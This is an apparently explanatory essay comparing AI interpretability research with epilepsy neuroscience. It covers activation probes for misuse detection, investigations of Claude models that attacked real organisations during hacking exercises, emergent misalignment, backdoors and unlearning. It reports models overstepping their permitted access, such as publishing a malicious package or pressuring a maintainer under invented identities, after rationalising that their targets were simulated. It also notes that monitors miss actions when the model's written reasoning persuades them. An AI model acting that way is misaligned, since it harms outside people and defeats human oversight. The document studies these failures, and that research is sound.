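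All of this comes from one simulated benchmark, where attacks appear at predictable moments, and real traffic may contain other shortcuts. But simulation is typical of the field, where the training data for such monitoring probes is "almost always synthetic", according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how well such a probe works outside its synthetic training data. They asked GPT-4o to write about 8,000 high-stakes and low-stakes messages, where high-stakes means that the model's response could contribute to serious harm. They trained probes on a Llama model's activations for these messages and tested them on six outside datasets, most of them containing text from real people. The mean AUROC was high, at 0.916, but with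 a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases.

McKenzie and colleagues used test sets that were half high-stakes and half low-stakes. At that balance, about 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct, but if one real interaction in 100 were high-stakes, only about 30% would be. They also removed cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or was unsure about, so training and testing both lacked the borderline messages that occur in real use. They recommend using the probe as a first filter and not on its own.

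Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but the classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency", an edit that works as a small matched control. The probe did far better overall than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than a list of alarming words. Further training on as few as 32 examples from the target datasets improved it, and with more examples it outperformed the best model that McKenzie and colleagues had simply prompted for the task. The synthetic examples still helped even when 256 target examples were available.

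*Coverage, Not Difficulty* follows this up and concludes that the amount of synthetic data a probe needs depends on how many kinds of case the data has to cover, not on how hard each kind is to recognise. If so, more examples of a kind already in the data would be a poor substitute for examples of a missing kind.

Google DeepMind met this problem with inputs of different lengths. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that were mostly code and nearly a million tokens long. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests, because one harmful sentence barely changes the average over so much code. A more flexible probe missed 88%. A third, which relied on the highest-scoring tokens, missed none but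 flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts, because the highest score among a million tokens is likely to be high by chance.

The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over short stretches of a prompt and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long ordinary ones, although they had trained it only on short prompts. Because real attacks are rare, they counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when choosing thresholds. Some of their ordinary examples came from real use, with personal information removed, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini.

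Newer probes detect more, but we still can't easily tell how they would behave on everyday traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for a model from the developer Reflection AI. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation, and it catches 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Those harmless conversations are deliberately difficult, so we can't infer from the 5% how often the probe would flag ordinary ones. An AI judge labelled a chunk only when every line of reasoning it considered led to the same verdict. The unlabelled chunks stayed in the conversations as context, but the probe was not directly trained or scored on them, so the result leaves out the cases that are hardest to classify, as in McKenzie and colleagues' data.

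Even a threshold set on ordinary inputs can become wrong when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, and made 18 comparisons across 16 public updates. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because an update can raise every score without changing their order. If false alarms in the original example rose similarly, from 1% to 15% of the runs that go well, the share of warnings that are correct would fall from 0.09% to 0.006%. In the nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, Shire and Kim restored the intended rate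 by resetting the threshold on harmless prompts, which required no new examples of failure.

Ordinary runs are also useful when researchers have very few failures to learn from. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. They added 1,750 ordinary emails for the spam task and 340 honest answers for the dishonesty task. Compared with using equally few negatives, this raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared. The extra negatives did not clearly help the spam probes on text messages, which the probes had not been trained on, and Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept compared with the misalignment they hope to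 detect. Still, the method suits developers, who would have far more ordinary runs than failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, collecting ten failures takes about a million runs, which also provides about 999,990 ordinary ones.

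## What did the 2026 incident investigations learn by looking inside the models?

Investigators learned more by rerunning the models with small changes than by reading their activations. The main case is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four incidents. In each, Claude models working on simulated hacking exercises had an open internet connection by mistake and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

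In July, Anthropic based its first explanation on the models' written reasoning. Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation, so the company reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Its revised view is that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. The researchers read the activations to check whether the models' statements matched their internal state.

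### Seven runs out of how many?

The four incidents cover seven runs, because four runs of one exercise attacked the same company and count as one incident. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident was found among them in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

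Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but that is not a useful failure rate for Claude. Many of those runs presumably had no route to the internet, and the sources Anthropic names, such as red-team work and reinforcement learning, are mostly its own testing and training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 AISI runs. Anthropic also built a simulation of the exercises in which an automated auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour.

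| Runs counted | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wide search, all models | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Anthropic's first search, all models | 6 of 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's test, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's simulated version, Mythos 5 only | 123 of 150 | 82% |

The four rows cover different models and define harm differently, so they don't estimate the same rate. They still show how much a rate depends on which runs are in the denominator.

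Anthropic reports what it found inside the model for only two of the seven runs, the Mythos 5 run and one by an unreleased research model of similar ability.

### What the activations suggested

The researchers used two tools. The NLA describes an activation in words. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. If an activation resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it doesn't write the word.

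When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, although the text contained no hedging. This is the only reading of Mythos 5's internals for which Anthropic gives a comparison, and the difference is small. All the positions come from one transcript, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so they are not independent observations. Anthropic also does not describe what the control sentences were about. Any debatable claim might make "probably" a little more likely, whether or not the model doubts it.

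Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. The researchers counted only cases where the surrounding text neither used the word "real" nor questioned the simulation, so the NLA wasn't just repeating the text.

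But an NLA can invent details, and "a real payment page" may only mean that the page loaded properly. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often the same signal appears when a model correctly calls a website simulated. Anthropic had suitable runs for this comparison in its own simulated exercises, but it did not follow up on them as extensively.

The researchers also interrupted the transcripts with questions and read the activations while the model answered. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. Of these, 103 (4%) showed a stable signal of rationalisation, meaning that at least ten tokens carried the signal in at least three of five NLA readings. One NLA description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the NLA may simply have summarised the text, since the model really was writing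 an argument that its situation was simulated. These answers have no comparison group either.

The researchers asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Ten of the 210 gave a stable rationalisation signal. The researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model acknowledged that the targets were real and chose to stop.

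This is a better design, but ten cases is very few, and Anthropic does not give the number of answers that stopped. If they were the 15 left over from the 225, and rationalisation signals were just as common in them (10/210, or 4.8%), the chance of finding none would be (1 − 10/210)¹⁵, or about 48%. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 62 answers without a signal.

The two groups also differ in more than honesty. Answers in which the model stops contain no argument for continuing, so the NLA has no justification to describe. A closer control would be an answer that argues for continuing in an exercise that really is simulated, similar to the harmless look-alikes Kale and Vishwanath used to test their probes.

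Apart from those answers, the NLA picked up a consistent rationalisation signal at one point in the research model's transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. The researchers found no evidence that the model was withholding doubts elsewhere in its reasoning. So even in this small sample, no single internal pattern explained both models.

Anthropic calls the evidence from the models' internals weak, and inconclusive on its own. The NLA can make things up, the template lens only scores single words, and results from both tools depend on details of how researchers set them up. The researchers trust the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But they acknowledge that these methods rely on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly.

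### The same model with different evidence

The researchers made the most informative comparison without using activations, by showing each tool output from Mythos 5's run, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. These copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It interpreted the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address the question in 27%.

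The copies had an advantage because the researchers asked them directly whether each output was real. This explains little of the gap, since the original model chose "real" less than 2% of the time even among the actions where it took a position. A more serious problem is that Mythos 5 had been told in the exercise that it had no internet access, while the copies saw the outputs without that context. Mythos 5 therefore had some reason to expect a simulation, and this test cannot separate reasonable expectation from bias. It does show that Mythos 5 could recognise the outputs as real.

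The research model showed a smaller gap. Copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from its main period of deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in its own reasoning at the time. When the researchers replayed that period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a rare accident.

Answers to questions inserted at different points suggest that the bias in Mythos 5 grew after it committed to a plan. Around that point, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the model published the package. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often in answers that the researchers had described as private notes (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%).

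The researchers then edited the transcript at a point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, making it clearer that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

Blunter evidence worked better. When a line in the output said unambiguously that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never used its original route to publish the package, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum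 effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

Replays also made the research model's behaviour look worse than the original run had. In that run, it eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone could have misled an investigator into concluding that the model backs off once it knows a target is real. The model might still have stopped later in the replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. But if the decisions were closely related, it could have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

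In Claude Opus 4.7's incident, the model already recognised that its target was a real company. Adding a record of the company's registration made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the target in about two-thirds of replays. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read pages or data. Its problem was apparently different from Mythos 5's, because it accepted that the company was real but assumed it had permission.

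These comparisons are stronger evidence than the activations because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. But most replays began after the model had already done something questionable, a second model simulated the outside world's responses, and other models graded the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

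### The UK institute's investigation

AISI's incident gives a partly independent check on Mythos 5, because a different organisation designed and ran the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

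AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, an important difference from Anthropic's incidents. In some runs, an error in the task description had led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. That error cannot fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs where the model had the instructions it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how Mythos 5 responded to better information. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The team edited the summary from just before the attack, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

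After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample after all 16 edits. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The team notes that such an instruction would normally come from a user or the system's own instructions, so placing it in a summary may have weakened its effect.

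Six of the seven models in this experiment, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to be specific to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic's training. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three models, all versions of Claude.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of the simulation. Neuroscientists do not face this sampling bias with epilepsy patients. Simulated failures are most informative about models that mistake them for real ones, and the newest models seem the least likely to do so.

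These findings come from behaviour and written reasoning, so they support Anthropic's behavioural results but do not test its readings of the models' internals.

### Choosing cases before anyone notices a failure

All of this work began after someone found a failure. Waiting for that is risky, because a model's reasoning can persuade both the model and a monitor. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when the written reasoning was removed. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. A set of failures collected with such a monitor would over-represent models that describe their own misbehaviour.

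Another approach is to monitor a model's activations on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an April report on the abilities and safety of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes doing this for transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Researchers can then choose a transcript to examine based on what the model computed, without first knowing that anything went wrong.

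They still have to decide what to look for. The card's analyses of internals concern overly aggressive actions, cover-ups and unspoken awareness of being tested or graded, all of which a safety team would already suspect. But Anthropic says it had not tracked biased reasoning closely before the September investigation, so a monitor based on its concerns in April could easily have missed it.

A simple version of such a monitor would flag the 1% of transcripts in which a chosen feature was most active. It would flag 10,000 out of a million transcripts whether five or 5,000 of the million contained a cover-up, so the flagged share would not measure how common cover-ups are. But by reading the flagged transcripts, researchers would learn what else activates the feature, including harmless work, which they could not learn from a folder of incidents. To find out what the monitor misses, they would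 also have to read a random sample of the other 990,000.

Incidents can improve this kind of search by suggesting new things to look for. After the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic searched training transcripts for cases where a model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. It found them in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in a group of computer tasks where the intended solution was unavailable. In those tasks the model was right that the websites were simulated. Other models did this search by reading text, but the same episodes would be useful controls for the NLA's "this is real" signal.

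Examining a model's internals before release also does not ensure that a developer will foresee an incident. The developer may learn that the model represents an action as transgressive without learning how severely it will misbehave. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. That claim about awareness was firmer than the one Anthropic later made about the incident. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

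### How far the findings reach

There is good evidence that the model in the Mythos 5 run could have recognised the real internet, and that its written reasoning was a poor guide to what would stop it. We still don't know whether it internally represented its targets as real. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It has also published the transcript, which other researchers can reanalyse, but they don't have the activations to reanalyse.

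Mythos 5 appears unusually prone to this behaviour, based on evidence from more than one run. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, which were impossible to complete, it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the next-worst model and about a third for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But it was not the worst on every test. It tried to get out of a restricted environment less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (59% versus 70%), and several older Claude models had worse average scores on a separate test of biased reasoning.

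Training explains part of the difference. Anthropic had removed some exercises that teach models to accept failure and respect limits, because the exercises seemed to make the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that started from the same point midway through training but received a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Because this experiment varied the training itself, it supports a causal claim that reading the incident transcript could not. The result doesn't fully explain the incident, and Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

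The behavioural results extend to other models, though at very different rates. Anthropic reports internal readings for only two runs, by two of its own models, and gives no comparable readings from models that behaved well in the same situation, so the internal findings can't be extended in the same way. All of the models might have a "this is real" signal, in which case it could not explain why some attacked and others stopped.

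Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in everyday use when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack, which is plausible given how specific the circumstances were. But it does not know how often those circumstances, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise outside its tests. Before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test, and says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

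## Do failures run on the same internal parts as ordinary behaviour?

Even if the signals Anthropic read inside Mythos 5 during its attack were reliable, their value for understanding Claude's ordinary behaviour would depend on whether the parts involved also produce that behaviour. When they do, studying a failure can reveal something about their ordinary work, as H.M.'s surgery did for memory. But if those parts produce only the failure, researchers could understand it completely without learning anything about the rest of the system.

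### Speech neurons and epileptic discharges

Neuroscientists can now test this in single neurons. Between seizures, people with epilepsy have interictal discharges, brief abnormal bursts of brain activity that can occur thousands of times a day. Silva, Marathe and colleagues recorded these discharges at the University of California, San Francisco, for *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026). They used Neuropixels probes, hair-thin devices that each carry 384 active electrodes. A probe goes straight down through the layers of the cortex, and one recording picked up 189 neurons at once. The patients were awake during surgery, and the probes went into diseased tissue that the surgeons were about to remove.

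The team screened 24 recordings from 11 patients and kept the nine that contained at least 50 discharges. These came from only four patients and included 1,152 neurons and 1,094 discharges. Between 23% and 85% of the neurons in each recording changed their firing around a discharge. Reed and colleagues had found such changes in a much smaller share of neurons, but they studied discharges in the hippocampus.

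Three of the four patients also listened to spoken sentences. Silva and colleagues counted a neuron as encoding speech if the sounds in the sentences predicted enough of its firing. In these patients, 452 neurons changed their firing during discharges, and 348 of those (77%) also encoded speech. This is the basis for UCSF's statement in a press release that nearly 80% of the neurons involved in discharges were also involved in language and perception. The other 104 neurons may have ordinary functions too, since the task tested only speech perception.

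The overlap is less striking if most neurons in that part of the brain respond to speech anyway. Another 120 neurons encoded speech but did not change during discharges. If 36 neurons had neither encoded speech nor changed during discharges, 468 of 608 neurons (77%) would have encoded speech, and the neurons involved in discharges would have been no more likely than the rest to do so. If 200 had done neither, the overall share would have been 61%, and the neurons involved in discharges would have been more likely than the rest to encode speech.

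Silva and colleagues leave open whether discharges preferentially recruit neurons involved in cognition or just whichever neurons are nearby. Among neurons that both encoded speech and changed their activity during discharges, those that changed more also encoded speech more strongly (r = 0.43). This hints at a preference, although a neuron could score highly on both measures because it fires a lot. Either way, most of the neurons involved in these discharges also had an ordinary function.

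The overlap does not show that speech perception depends on these particular neurons. The review *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language* notes that single-neuron recordings, like brain scans, find what takes part in a function, which may not be essential to it. There is only limited evidence here that discharges disrupt thinking. One patient, whose reaction times were measured during a word task, responded more slowly in ten trials with a discharge during or just before the word than in 90 trials without one.

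Even when a failure involves the same neurons as normal function, studying the failure alone does not necessarily show what those neurons normally do. During a discharge, some neurons fired most around its sharp peak, others fell silent, and others became active afterwards. Recordings of the discharges alone would have shown when each neuron joined in, but not which speech sounds it responds to. Silva and colleagues know about the overlap because they also recorded the same neurons while the patients listened to sentences.

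Language models can also use shared parts in different patterns. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) identified about 5% of a model's neurons as important for safe behaviour. Copying over the activations of these neurons alone restored more than 90% of the safety performance. They overlapped heavily with the neurons that mattered most for being helpful, but safety and helpfulness required different patterns of activation. A list of the neurons involved in an unsafe answer would therefore look much like a list of those involved in a helpful one.

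### Villains in the training data

Researchers often study a fault in a language model by deliberately creating it. They finetune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen to produce the fault. The result is called a model organism, a term from biology, where researchers study flies or mice partly to understand other species.

Finetuning a model on examples of one fault sometimes causes misbehaviour far beyond those examples, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model finetuned to write insecure code went on to advocate enslaving humans. The training examples contained nothing about enslaving anyone, so the model must have drawn on something it had already learned.

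In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked inside GPT-4o for the source of the misbehaviour that follows finetuning on bad data. They used a dictionary of about two million features and compared which were active before and after the finetuning. One feature controlled the misbehaviour more strongly than any other. They then searched the text used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue documents of all kinds. The passages that activated the feature most were quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

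A model needs something like this feature to continue a story with a villain in it. Finetuning on bad data seems to have increased the feature's activity when the model was answering as an assistant. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

Later studies broadly agree. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports that features for villains and gaslighting became more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the thousand features whose activity fell most and found that some of them normally suppress the misbehaviour, so the fault involves reduced activity in some features as well as increased activity in others.

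In the most careful comparison, Vetter and colleagues finetuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a matched version of each on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice did so at most 0.42% of the time. The team ranked features by how much more active they were in the harmful-advice version, then picked about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant and steered with them.

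About one in five of these features could make a well-behaved version of the model misbehave. The largest effect was in Gemma 3 27B, where turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after finetuning. The team also tested randomly chosen features from the same rankings in three models, and these almost never had this effect. When the team searched a million web documents for text that activated the features that caused misbehaviour, it found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

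However, finetuning on those stories did not reliably produce the fault, while finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. The format or the machine-written phrasing must also matter, so the passages that activate a feature most strongly are an incomplete guide to what will make it cause a fault.

The experiment also shows that a list of differences between a faulty model and a normal one can mislead. Most of the 200 features that changed the most had no apparent connection to misalignment and concerned things like prompt structure. How much a feature changed did not predict whether steering with it would cause the fault.

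These studies could miss new parts. OpenAI trained its dictionary on the base model, before the bad finetuning, because it expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. The dictionaries for the open models also came from models without the fault. Such a dictionary can show that an old feature has become more active, but it has no entry for a pattern that finetuning created. Suppressing old features partly tests whether new patterns matter. In Gemma 2, suppressing one old feature cut misalignment to about 1% in all three fields, which leaves little for a new pattern to explain. But suppressing the features that best induced the fault in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it, so the evidence against new patterns is weaker overall than that one result would suggest.

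Faults that use ordinary parts can help researchers learn about ordinary function, but an alarm based on a villain feature would also flag harmless fiction writing. The same problem could arise with reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified an internal state associated with a task going badly, without using any examples of hacking, and found by steering that this state drives hacking. Tasks presumably go badly far more often than models cheat at them, so an alarm based on this state could flag many models that aren't cheating.

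### The same neuron before and after

Researchers can avoid relying on a dictionary by comparing individual neurons. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation a, and adds a times a fixed vector v to the list of numbers that passes through the layers. With many neurons, the list x becomes

x + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Finetuning can change what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to its layer's output, but it doesn't create or move neurons. The thousandth neuron in a layer therefore corresponds exactly to the thousandth neuron in that layer before finetuning. Neurologists have no comparable record of a patient's brain from before the illness.

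In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in finetuned open models with the same neuron before finetuning. They used model organisms with three kinds of fault: backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, it may become fond of cats after training on lists of numbers.

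Finetuning adds no neurons, so a fault has to use existing ones. Shone and Dunlap found that it also reuses the functions those neurons acquired in pretraining. They located the neurons behind the trained behaviours and used the comparison to build auditing methods that can find such a behaviour from the weights. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a dictionary can provide, because a neuron that had taken on a new function would also have appeared in the comparison.

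Finetuning for a useful purpose can work the same way. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) traced how Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model built on Llama 3.1, judges whether PowerShell scripts are malicious. Foundation-Sec and the general-purpose Llama model used the same attention head in the first layer to detect relevant tokens and the same later layer to combine the information. Security training mainly changed which heads in that later layer contributed most.

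Reuse might also explain why faults spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) proposes that the prompts in the bad training data and the prompts used to test the model share internal patterns before finetuning. Training the model to respond differently to one set would then change its response to the other, and the change would be larger where the patterns overlap more. If this is right, researchers could estimate how far a fault will spread by studying the model before finetuning.

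### Knowledge that is hidden, not removed

Developers sometimes want a model to lose certain knowledge, such as knowledge that would help with cyberattacks. Unlearning methods train the model to forget a chosen set of texts, and success usually means a low score on questions about those texts. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained this way and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism that resembles a backdoor.

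These models may still have the knowledge, with something added that blocks its use, though a neuropsychologist who saw only the test scores might conclude that they had lost the parts that store it. If the knowledge is intact, the failure comes largely from the addition, and explaining the failure would reveal much more about that addition than about how models store facts. So the evidence that failures reuse ordinary parts does not automatically apply to every installed fault, even within the same study.

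Retraining experiments support the same conclusion. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), someone who wants the knowledge back can defeat current unlearning methods with a few steps of finetuning. That would be surprising if the model had to learn the material from scratch. The paper adds that models aren't organised in a way that suits removing specific knowledge without affecting the rest.

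Developers may be able to build models with separate parts from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that confines chosen knowledge to its own part of the model, which developers can then remove. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many finetuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. Language models can therefore have separate parts, but these existed because the researchers trained the model that way.

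### Installed faults and natural ones

Most of this evidence comes from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a fault. They are useful for the same reason as laboratory animals with deliberate brain lesions, because the researcher knows the cause and can compare the subject with a healthy one. The control is even better than in animals, since the healthy and faulty models can start out identical. But a fault that is trained in quickly may not resemble one that develops over months of varied training.

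*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested 33 model organisms and found an obvious sign that they are unusual. The researchers fed random web text to each model and its original version, then took the difference between their activations. This difference often revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the text was unrelated to the fault. For a model trained to love cats, it pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and adding more of it to the model's activations turned a joke about a barista into one about cats.

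An AI agent that could see these differences identified specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect that overfitting left this trace, because every finetuning example shared one theme. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended fault less well. An interpretability tool that works by finding such a trace might miss a fault that arose naturally and left no trace.

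Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, came closer to a direct comparison. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The most realistic method altered some of the data in one of the model's original training stages, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

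These more natural quirks were often harder for interpretability tools to detect than those added afterwards. Quirks learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. No other training method made quirks consistently easy or hard to detect across quirks, tools and types of model. The results suggest that tests on standard model organisms exaggerate how well the tools would find natural faults, but they don't show by how much.

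Installing a fault clumsily can also make it harder to uncover. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, such as one about when to buy a car. Installing the rule had caused unintended damage, as a surgical lesion can. The models' general chat quality was about 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. They retrained the models with a gentler method. Where this restored more of a model's general ability, a tool that translates activations into words tended to become better at uncovering the rule.

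The method used to install a fault may even create it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that subliminal learning results from LoRA, a popular finetuning method that saves resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If so, one of the three faults in Shone and Dunlap's study reflects how researchers finetune models more than how models learn in general.

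Findings from one installed fault do not necessarily apply to another of the same kind. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with a pattern built from an earlier Anthropic study, which had used it to detect backdoored "sleeper agents". It worked no better than random patterns. This does not contradict the earlier study, which had not used the pattern for control, but the pattern clearly does not switch off backdoors in general. A pattern built from each backdoor's own trigger worked better, but building one requires knowing the trigger.

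*In vivo neuronal firing patterns during human epileptiform discharges* compares natural and induced disturbances in 11 patients, with 66 neurons recorded during spontaneous discharges and 151 after a single electrical pulse. The same four responses appeared in both cases. During discharges, 39% of neurons responded only with a short burst of firing, compared with 25% after a pulse. Another 32% did not change during discharges, compared with 50% after a pulse. The researchers concluded that the two events start differently but activate a common mechanism. All the patients were being assessed for epilepsy, so the study can't show whether a healthy brain would react to the pulse in the same way.

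Nobody seems to have done the equivalent with a language model, which would mean taking a fault that arose in ordinary training, installing the same fault in a clean copy and comparing the two models' internals. Emergent misalignment could serve as the fault, because it can also arise by accident when reinforcement learning rewards the wrong behaviour, according to research that Vetter and colleagues cite.

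For now, the best evidence of a link comes from jailbreaks, which make an unaltered model fail. OpenAI's researchers found that the jailbreak prompts that most strongly activated the toxic persona feature were those that try to persuade the model that it is a different character. This feature, which also responds to villains in fiction, therefore connects an installed fault to a failure that ordinary users can cause. Other kinds of jailbreak activated the feature less, so they may work through different parts.

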